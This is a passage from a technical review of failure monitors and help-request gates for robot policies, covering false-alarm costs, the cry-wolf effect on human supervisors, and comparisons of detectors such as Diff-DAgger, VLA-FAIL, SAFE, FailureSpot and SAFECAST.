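Errors on successive images cluster, though. If false alarms come in runs of 30 images, the same 18 flagged images a minute amount to 0.6 runs a minute, so the supervisor is interrupted 36 times an hour, which is far less than 18 times a minute but still often.

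An engineer can also smooth the alarm, much as FIRE does, by requiring several outputs in a row above the cut-off. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce 18 false alarms a minute to about one in nine hours, and would delay a correct alarm by only two images, or 67 milliseconds. But a run of 30 errors would still set off the alarm at its third image. To suppress such runs, the gate has to require more than 30 outputs in a row. A car at 50 miles per hour travels over 22 metres in that time, and the driver's takeover time starts only after that.

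Smoothing also causes misses. If a classifier flags each image of a disagreement with an independent probability of 90%, it has only a 4% chance of flagging 31 in a row. A rule that requires flags on 35 of the last 45 images allows for gaps and would sound the alarm after about 39 images of disagreement, or 1.3 seconds, but a disagreement that lasts half a second would never trigger it.

*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes such thresholds as the dominant way to protect operators from false alarms, but warns that they need subjective tuning and may suppress true alarms that occur only once. The paper also describes a model that learns from the alerts an operator dismisses and hides similar ones. This would work well for nuisance alarms, but if an operator wrongly dismissed a correct alarm, the model would learn to hide similar correct alarms.

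### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues studied how robots' requests for help affect people who have other work. Ten participants, aged 18 to 37, each supervised three simulated robots that were putting rings on pegs. Between requests they played Concentration, a game of matching face-down cards, which stood in for work that needs continual focus. When a chime sounded, they switched to the control screen and steered the robot until it no longer needed help. If other robots were waiting, they helped those too before going back to the cards.

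Each participant did this with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, in random order. They also used the human-gated HG-DAgger, watching all three robots on video instead of playing cards. Each run lasted 350 steps, which took about ten minutes with the robot-gated methods and 13 with HG-DAgger because its three video views took longer to render. The table gives averages per run.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
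|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Supervisor actions | 234 | 220 | 179 | 198 |
| Tasks completed by the three robots | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 | – |
| Steps each robot spent waiting for help | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 | – |
| Seconds the person spent steering | 448 | 415 | 365 | 533 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, probably because it asked for help at more useful moments. The number of interruptions alone doesn't explain the difference, since LazyDAgger interrupted people only about two more times per run, yet its robots completed little more than half as many tasks. ThriftyDAgger's participants still steered a robot at about half of all steps, so three robots of this quality took up much of one person's time.

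SafeDAgger's interruptions seem to have taken up people's time more than they hurt their concentration. Subtracting the steering time from the length of each run gives a rough estimate of free time. Participants found about 6.4 pairs of cards per free minute with SafeDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but they found pairs at about the same rate in their free time.

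The interruptions did affect how people felt. After all four runs, participants rated each method from 1 to 5 for mental demand and frustration. Both ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger and significantly higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants found it hard to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they were frustrated at making so little progress in the card game. Frustration apparently did not depend mainly on the robots' success, since LazyDAgger's robots completed no more tasks than HG-DAgger's.

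Hoque and colleagues measured interruptions but don't report how many of the requests were false alarms, made when the learner's action was within tolerance. Participants felt that SafeDAgger repeatedly asked for help in very similar states. This would happen if its false alarms came in clusters, or if the alarms were correct but control went back to the robot too early. Early returns are a plausible cause because SafeDAgger's interventions lasted about 11 actions on average, compared with 22 or 23 for the other two robot-gated methods.

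### When people stop trusting the alarm

The burden formula counts the time a false alarm takes up, but a false alarm may also change how the supervisor responds to the next alarm. People who have heard many false alarms may react to a correct one late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Psychologists distinguish compliance, how readily someone acts when an alarm sounds, from reliance, how much someone trusts that nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent.

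*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) provides the clearest evidence from anything like a robot. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for equipment failures. One group had no alarm for these failures and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The table shows the results for failures that occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

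| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the pilot detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alarm to first look at the gauges | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

Busy pilots did much worse with an alarm prone to false alarms than with no alarm, although at least two-thirds of its alerts were correct. They took longer to look at the gauges, then spent about another seven seconds checking them before responding. When pilots were less busy, all groups detected every failure, and any alarm made them faster.

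The experiment was small, with about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot. The researchers also told the pilots beforehand which kind of error their alarm tended to make, so some of the delay may come from being told this rather than from experiencing false alarms.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested false alarms in a laboratory task without robots. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while checking a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group's alarm gave 40 correct alarms and 32 false ones. These students took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with a perfect alarm. Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures.

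False alarms also made the students worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Misses had this effect too, but did not slow the students' responses when an alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so may damage trust in the whole system.

In that experiment, 56% of the alarms were correct, about twice the share in the 2% example above. A discrepancy classifier with the error rates in that example would therefore leave its supervisor worse off than the students were.

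Real air-traffic controllers seem to have coped with a similar share of false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert, which suggests that they were following the traffic themselves rather than relying on the alerts. A supervisor who works on another task until a chime sounds isn't following the robot in this way.

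Results from driving are also mixed. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, when drivers had to ask the system for information, they complied less with its requests to take over if the information was 67% accurate than if it was always accurate. Accuracy made no difference to compliance when the system gave the reason along with the request. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they did not. Its own participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

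Few of these studies involved robots. Wickens and Dixon's pilots flew a simulated drone. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation and Individual Differences on Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), people managed four simulated ground robots with a program that recommended routes. Whether the program was prone to false alarms or to misses affected how well people spotted targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. None of the studies tested a discrepancy classifier, so the size of the cry-wolf effect on a robot's supervisor is unknown.

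If the effect is large, false alarms cause supervisors to leave many correct alarms unanswered. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of disagreements, but its busy supervisor responds to only 42% of correct alarms, as the drone pilots did. The robot then gets help with only 38% of its disagreements. Lowering the cut-off to catch more disagreements could therefore reduce the number of errors that get corrected. The cost-based cut-off doesn't account for this, because it assigns a fixed cost to each false alarm.

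### Rerunning the same moment with and without help

A false alarm can also spoil a task that the robot was about to complete. Measuring this requires knowing what would have happened without the handover. We can't find that out on a real robot because we can't repeat the exact same moment, but in a simulator we can save the moment and run it again without the handover.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, do this for runtime monitors, programs that watch a robot policy and raise an alarm when they expect it to fail. They tested monitors on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which controlled a simulated arm in tabletop tasks. Their method works like this:

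1. The policy attempts the task normally. It outputs a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk, and the program saves the complete state of the simulator and policy at the start of each chunk.
2. The program restores a saved state and runs the attempt again from there, adding slight noise to the arm's movements. It does this at least four times, and up to 16 times where the outcome is close.
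3. In some of these branches the policy simply continues. In others the arm first performs a fixed recovery movement: it freezes, in some cases lowers and opens its gripper, and backs away. The policy then tries again.
4. The program estimates the chance of success for each option from the branches. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of that chance is at least 50%.

The full data set has 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the conditions of each task. In only 14 of those failures could the policy recover by continuing from at least one saved state. With the recovery movement, the number rose to 33. The movement made no difference for π0.5 (25 of 55 failures either way), and it reduced the number of recoverable failures for deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. For one of these,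 the number fell from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether a robot can recover therefore depends on the kind of help it gets as well as on the state it is in.

### When acting on good predictions makes things worse

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated whether acting on the alarms would be worthwhile. In their main calculation, the attempt stops when an alarm sounds, the scene is reset and a new attempt begins. They measure cost in resets and set the cost of each step so that a typical successful attempt comes to a tenth of a reset.

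A correct alarm saves little under this model. All 262 failures in the data were attempts that ran out of time after 220 steps, and a failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so an alarm only makes the reset come sooner. A false alarm wastes much more than that, because the robot abandons an attempt that would have succeeded and then needs a reset and at least one new attempt.

If p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, S the saving from a correct alarm and K the net cost of a false one, the alarm breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

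f* = p / (1 − p) · d · S / K

One of the monitors counts how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre between chunks. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, p was 0.137 and d was 0.879. The monitor's alarms on failed attempts came at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the time limit, so S was about 0.09 resets. K was about 1.24. The break-even rate is then

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 0.01

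or 1.01% before rounding. The engineer's target for the monitor would have been too high at 5%, and its actual false-alarm rate on new attempts was 7.25%.

In 1,000 attempts, this monitor would catch about 121 failures, saving 11 resets' worth of time. It would also interrupt about 63 attempts that would have succeeded, losing 78 resets' worth. The net loss is 67 resets over roughly 800 completed tasks, or 0.084 per task, which agrees with the 0.0835 that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report. In the two main tests, even a detector that spotted every failure at the first step would lose time overall if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%.

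The same monitor looks excellent on a common detection measure, the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one. It reached 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing. Much of that result comes from the length of the attempts. Every failure lasts 220 steps, so a program that only counts chunks reaches a perfect 1.000 once the attempt is over. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted the measure to an early part of each attempt, the monitor's result fell to 0.637.

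The other monitors lost money for different reasons. One modelled on SAFE, which reads the policy's internal features, ranked failures well but raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful attempts. Its threshold had been set on other data to target a rate of 5%. A monitor that measures how much eight sampled actions disagree had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% with π0.5, but its estimated cost was still slightly higher than never intervening. A timer that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 cost less than the monitor that tracks the arm's movement.

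The real monitors did better on standard detection and timing scores in 61 of 75 comparisons. In the 15 comparisons of cost, no monitor did better than never intervening. The comparisons are not independent, because they use overlapping data and related scores.

Replacing the reset with the recovery movement reduced the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but the two main tests still did not establish a saving. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new attempts. Alarms did reduce the cost in some tests where the policy failed more often. The largest saving, 0.043 resets per task, came where 34% of attempts failed. As in the example at the start, the same false-alarm rate does less harm when real failures are common.

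None of this involved a human supervisor or a discrepancy classifier. After a false alarm from such a classifier, the supervisor can usually continue the same attempt, so K would be smaller than if the robot had to reset and start again. K would instead have to account for the interruption and perhaps for the supervisor responding more slowly to the next alarm.

The result also depends on failures wasting time but breaking nothing, as in these simulations. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to more than about 0.6 resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the monitor that tracks the arm's movement would be worth using even with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%. But it is doubtful that the alarm would come early enough, because in more than half of the failures where the policy could at some point have recovered by continuing, the alarm came after the last such point.

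## Policies that can do a task in several correct ways

A discrepancy label compares the learner's action with the one the supervisor took, which is a poor test when another action would have been just as good. For example, a delivery robot may meet a box in the middle of a corridor and be able to pass it on either side. In the recordings, the supervisor steers at −0.3 (left) half the time and at 0.3 (right) the other half. One learner has learned both routes and chooses between them at random. Another has minimised its squared error, so it steers at 0, the average of the two commands, and hits the box.

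| | Learner that picks a side | Learner that steers at the average |
|---|---|---|
| Squared discrepancy | 0 or 0.36, equally often | always 0.09 |
| Average squared discrepancy | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Passes counted as unsafe, τ = 0.0025 | 50% | 100% |
| Passes counted as unsafe, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| Collisions | none | every time |

The learner that crashes has the lower average discrepancy. A tolerance τ of 0.1 is 2.5% of the largest possible squared distance, well within the range that Menda and colleagues tried on HalfCheetah. At that tolerance, half of the good learner's passes would be labeled as needing a supervisor, but none of the collisions would.

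A stricter tolerance catches the collisions but leaves the good learner's labels to chance. Nothing in the image shows which side the supervisor chose that day, so a classifier in front of the box can do no better than output 0.5, however much data it has. Any cut-off below 0.5 then produces an alarm at every box. The disagreement is brief, because once the robot is clearly on the left, the supervisor would go left too.

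Measuring a policy's uncertainty doesn't help much when there are several correct ways to do a task. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses a simple navigation task in which a robot can go round a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. Where the routes split, separately trained copies of the policy propose different directions, so the variance between their actions is high even though the training data cover that point well. DropoutDAgger has a similar problem. If the learner chooses each route equally often, only half of its outputs can be close to the supervisor's action, which is too few if its rule requires 60%.

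### Plans longer than one action

Many newer policies plan a whole action chunk at a time, which makes disagreement harder to define. In *FailureSpot*'s tests (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), a policy called π0 plans 50 actions at a time. The robot executes the first five, discards the other 45 and plans again.

Suppose the learner's steering differs from the supervisor's by 0.02 in the first five actions and by 0.2 in the rest. The average squared difference over the whole chunk is 0.036, more than 14 times Zhang and Cho's tolerance. Over the five actions that the robot executes, it is 0.0004, well within the tolerance. But comparing only those five may not distinguish a plan that ends at the box from one that passes it, because the two may begin in the same way. Lee and colleagues likewise write that, when disagreement is measured between copies of a policy, the differences can explode over a long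 sequence and the measure loses accuracy over a short one.

Two kinds of policy make these problems common. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of actions, so different starting numbers can lead to different valid routes. Vision-language-action models often use a related technique called flow matching, which *VLA-FAIL* explains as a way to avoid averaged actions. Both designs can keep the robot from steering into the box. But because these policies do take both routes, a discrepancy label can count a valid action as an error when the supervisor would have taken the other route.

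An engineer could try to fix the label by sampling several chunks and comparing the supervisor's actions with the nearest one. With eight samples and two equally likely routes, the chance that no sample follows the supervisor's route is 1 in 256. But the state would also count as safe if one sample matched the supervisor and the other seven led into the box. The methods below use other signs of failure instead of a comparison with the supervisor's actions.

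### How well a plan fits the training data

Diff-DAgger reuses the quantity that a diffusion policy minimises in training. The training program takes a chunk of the supervisor's actions, adds a known amount of random noise, and has the network predict what it needs to remove the noise. The squared error of this prediction is the diffusion loss. Lee and colleagues turn it into an alarm:

1. After training, a program computes the average loss for every observation and action chunk in the training data. It sets the threshold at a high quantile of these losses, usually the 99th percentile.
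2. During a run, the policy proposes a chunk. The program makes 512 noisy versions of it and averages the loss over them.
3. If the average is above the threshold at one or two checks in a row (the number depends on the task), the expert takes over and finishes the task.

In the corridor example, the network was trained on both routes, so it can remove noise added to either. A plan that leads straight into the box resembles neither route, so its loss should be high.

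Setting the threshold on training data probably makes the alarm too sensitive. A network fits its training data better than new data, so ordinary losses in new places will look high by comparison. The same difference in fit made the discrepancy classifier raise too few alarms.

In the most informative test, a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block into position. In one version, all the demonstrations came from an expert that prefers to turn the block anticlockwise, while in the other that expert alternated with one that prefers clockwise turns. Lee and colleagues trained each policy to succeed in roughly half of its attempts, then recorded 100 attempts without help.

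| | One expert: failures flagged | One expert: successes left alone | Two experts: failures flagged | Two experts: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 83% | 92% | 100% | 52% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 100% | 11% | 29% | 90% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 2% | 58% | 66% |

The ensemble raised far fewer alarms when the experts disagreed, although one would expect more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the diverging demonstrations made the copies disagree on the training data too, and since that disagreement set the alarm threshold, the gate became insensitive to truly unfamiliar states. Several correct routes can therefore cause either false alarms or misses, depending on how the threshold is set. The threshold settings and the number of demonstrations also differed between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the experts' disagreement. Within each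 version, all the methods had the same settings. Diff-DAgger did better than the older gates in both, though with two experts it still flagged nearly half of the successful attempts.

Diff-DAgger's alarms also led to better training data. With the same number of expert demonstrations, the two-expert policy that learned from camera images succeeded 79% of the time with Diff-DAgger, 71% with behaviour cloning, 68% with ThriftyDAgger and 59% with EnsembleDAgger. On a real arm, Diff-DAgger's policy stacked cubes in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for behaviour cloning, and loaded bread into a toaster in 19, compared with 16. With only 20 attempts, these real-arm differences could easily be due to chance.

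### Comparing the robot with its own last plan

According to *VLA-FAIL*, computing a diffusion loss dozens of times per plan is too slow for real-time use with large models. It proposes two scores that take less computation and don't need examples of failure.

The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current internal features and those of its training data. This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. The features also depend on the random numbers that each plan starts from, so the program computes them from the same random numbers every time, which means any change in them comes from the scene. The program computes the distance separately for each position in the chunk and keeps the largest value.

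The second score uses the part of a chunk that the robot never executes. Each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the previous one, so the program can compare the two:

mismatch = average of |old position − new position| / range of movement in the new plan

If the old plan puts the gripper at 30 centimetres and the new one puts it at 32, the mismatch is 0.05 when the gripper is sweeping across 40 centimetres, but 0.5 when it is moving only 4 centimetres to place a block. The score is a running average that gives nine-tenths of its weight to the past, so a robot that switches plans once in front of the box adds only a tenth of that mismatch to the score, and the effect fades. If the robot keeps switching, the score climbs.

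The robot raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, and conformal calibration sets both thresholds from successful runs. The ranking argument is the same as for Luo and colleagues' dangerous examples, but here it limits false alarms. With 20 successful runs and a 5% limit, each threshold is the highest value its score reached in any of those runs. A new successful run has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding it. With two thresholds, the chance of a false alarm can be up to twice that unless the engineer raises them.

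This limit applies to a whole run, however many decisions it contains, which suits a supervisor who counts interruptions, but it doesn't limit missed failures. One clumsy but successful run can also raise the threshold a lot, and the paper attributes the low detection rates of some methods to such outliers. On a real block task, the combined alarm caught 52% of the X-VLA model's failures and raised no false alarms. The plan mismatch alone caught 47%, and the feature distance alone caught 7%. For a second model, π0.5, the combined alarm caught 82% and the feature distance 3%.

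*VLA-FAIL* covers six real tasks with roughly 80 runs each. Its main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of runs that failed. The demonstrations for one task, which involved cups, solved it in different ways. On that task, the combined score reached an area of 0.93 for X-VLA and 0.63 for π0.5, compared with 0.89 and 0.41 for a detector that measures how widely sampled actions spread. These results fit the argument that spread is a poor warning sign when several actions are correct, although the combined score's result for π0.5 isn't good either.

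On LIBERO-Plus, the simulated benchmark with altered scenes, the combined score averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. Plan mismatch alone did slightly better (0.96 and 0.75), though its warnings came later for X-VLA. Monitoring adds only 3 milliseconds to a 136-millisecond planning step for X-VLA and 1 millisecond to a 77-millisecond step for π0.5.

Neither score can detect a failure when the policy's internal signals look normal. *VLA-FAIL* mentions a robot that confidently stops and one that smoothly does something other than what it was instructed to do.

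### Learning from runs that failed

*SAFE* trains a small network to classify each step of a run as part of a success or a failure, using the policy's features. A person or a simulator judges whether each run succeeded, and every step gets the label 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Passing the box on the left or on the right ends in success, so both get the label 0.

The classifier's threshold changes during a run because scores drift even in successful runs. In simplified form, the method averages the scores of successful runs at each time step, then finds the largest amount by which each run's score exceeds that average. With 99 runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the margin is the fifth-largest of these amounts. The threshold at each step is the average plus the margin.

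*SAFE* measures how well its scores separate failed runs from successful ones (0.5 is guessing). Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, its two versions averaged 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks they had trained on, and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. The best other method reached 0.74 on new tasks.

Training on examples of failure seems to help monitors on new tasks. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared several monitors on the π0.5 model, training on three tasks and testing on three others. One version of SAFE scored 0.93 on all tasks and 0.90 on new ones. A detector that measures how unusual the same features are dropped from 0.90 to 0.63, presumably because everything about a new task looks unusual. SAFE had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 300 failed runs and the other detector was not. VLA-FAIL's feature distance may also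 do worse on new tasks, though it is meant for policies trained on the task at hand.

Labelling every step of a run by the run's final outcome makes many labels wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that grasps a carrot properly and then fails to put it in a bowl. If a run of 300 steps goes wrong at step 200, two-thirds of its failure labels describe normal behaviour. Their method keeps the whole-run labels but trains the detector to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one, and to keep scores low before the sharpest rise.

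### Marking when a run went wrong

FailureSpot instead has people mark when a failure begins, but only in a few runs. Its detector also uses the policy's internal features as input, and Ma and colleagues train it in two stages. First, a program gives every step a rough failure score, based on the mismatch between successive plans and the size of the planned movements, and the detector learns to predict that score. Then people review the runs about which the detector is least certain and mark the step at which the robot first stopped making progress and, if it recovered, the step at which it did. The detector trains again on these labels. A labeling budget of 15% came to at most 23 marked runs for each policy. The threshold is a time-varying band, as in SAFE, calibrated on successful runs of the known tasks.

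All tests were in simulation, with 500 runs for each of three policies. The detector was trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones; no other conditions changed. The table compares it with SAFE on the new tasks. Both use the same type of small network.

| | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot, single steps | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| SAFE, single steps | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
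| FailureSpot, whole runs | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| SAFE, whole runs | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The marked moments helped a lot with π0 and somewhat less with π0-FAST, but they didn't help with OpenVLA on new tasks. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so successive plans don't overlap and the rough score lacks one of its main components.

A policy's own plans can be a misleading guide to whether it is failing. With the first stage alone, before anyone had marked a run, the π0 detector scored 0.31 on the steps of new tasks, clearly worse than guessing. π0 often fails by repeating the same useless grasp. Its plans then agree closely with each other, which is probably why the rough score classed them as normal behaviour. For π0-FAST, which tends to fail with wild swings, the first stage alone reached 0.73. A gate that relied on plan mismatch would presumably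 have the same problem with π0.

### When conditions change

The limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Otherwise, false alarms can far exceed the limit, as they did when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a SAFE-like monitor.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for such changes by also training and calibrating it on runs under altered conditions. They add distractor objects or clutter, reword the instruction, and let the policy attempt the task again. The input and whole-run labels stay the same, and successful runs from both the original and altered conditions set the threshold.

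The method was tested in simulation and on a real arm that faced new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives the average F1 score over permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
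| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row. But with π0 on the real arm, both did worse than a program that raises an alarm in every run. F1 gives such a program a high score when failures are common. If a share p of the runs fail, it scores 2p/(1 + p), so a score of 0.73 means about 58% of the runs failed. Nobody would want a monitor that interrupts every run, so the result reflects the choice of F1 as much as the quality of the methods. Averaging over permitted false-alarm rates as high as 90% also makes it hard to tell how well SAFECAST would do at a practical setting.

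Most of the gain on the real arm came from training on altered runs. That change alone raised F1 to 0.58 for π0 and 0.81 for π0-FAST, while altering only the calibration gave 0.45 and 0.75. The false-alarm limit still covers only the mixture of conditions that the engineer guessed in advance, so it doesn't apply to kinds of clutter or lighting that nobody tried.

### What these methods need and what they miss

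Judging a whole run as a success or failure takes much less work than labeling discrepancies between the robot and its supervisor, which requires the supervisor's action at every step. However, collecting examples of failure requires letting the robot fail.

| | What people supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy classifier | The supervisor's action in every training state | Danger within tolerance; plans that both learner and supervisor get wrong |
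| Diff-DAgger | Demonstrations | A wrong plan that resembles the training data |
| VLA-FAIL | Demonstrations and some successful runs | Confident, consistent failure |
| SAFE and SAFECAST | A verdict on each run, including failed ones | Kinds of failure absent from training |
| FailureSpot | Verdicts, plus the moment of failure in a few runs | Kinds of failure absent from training |

All these methods can compute a score before the robot carries out its next action, but their warnings may still come after the error. A discrepancy classifier is meant to flag the wrong action itself. In the example that *SAFE* illustrates, the features enter the "failure zone" when the robot drops a pot, which is too late to prevent the drop. Lee and colleagues show a run in which Diff-DAgger called the expert at 9.1 seconds, as a charger began to slip in the gripper. ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after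 the robot had dropped the charger, and EnsembleDAgger never called. At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, alarms came before the marked moment of failure on average, though some may have been late. VLA-FAIL's feature distance can flag an unfamiliar scene before anything goes wrong, but its plan mismatch detects a problem only after the robot has behaved erratically for a while.

### Whether anyone still trains on disagreement

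None of the detectors for vision-language-action models described here learns from the distance between the robot's action and a supervisor's. Park and colleagues sort existing failure detectors into four families: those that flag departures from successful runs, those that query a vision-language model, those that compare several sampled actions, and classifiers trained on failure labels. They don't describe any family as trained on disagreement with a supervisor. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, likewise looks for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress.

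Some interactive training methods still measure the discrepancy between the supervisor's actions and the policy's, since a supervisor is already available. AIM (Cai et al., 2025) takes its labels from this discrepancy but scores one proposed action at a time. ConformalDAgger measures the supervisor's distance from a policy that plans 16 positions ahead, but it uses the result to adjust intervals and not to train a classifier.

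The reported comparisons of Diff-DAgger, VLA-FAIL, SAFE, FailureSpot and SAFECAST with other detectors don't include a trained discrepancy classifier, so the case against discrepancy labels for these policies rests mainly on the argument about forks and chunks. How often such a classifier would fail in practice depends on how much of the task allows more than one correct action. A robot that spends most of its time inserting plugs, where only one movement works, might rarely face such a choice.
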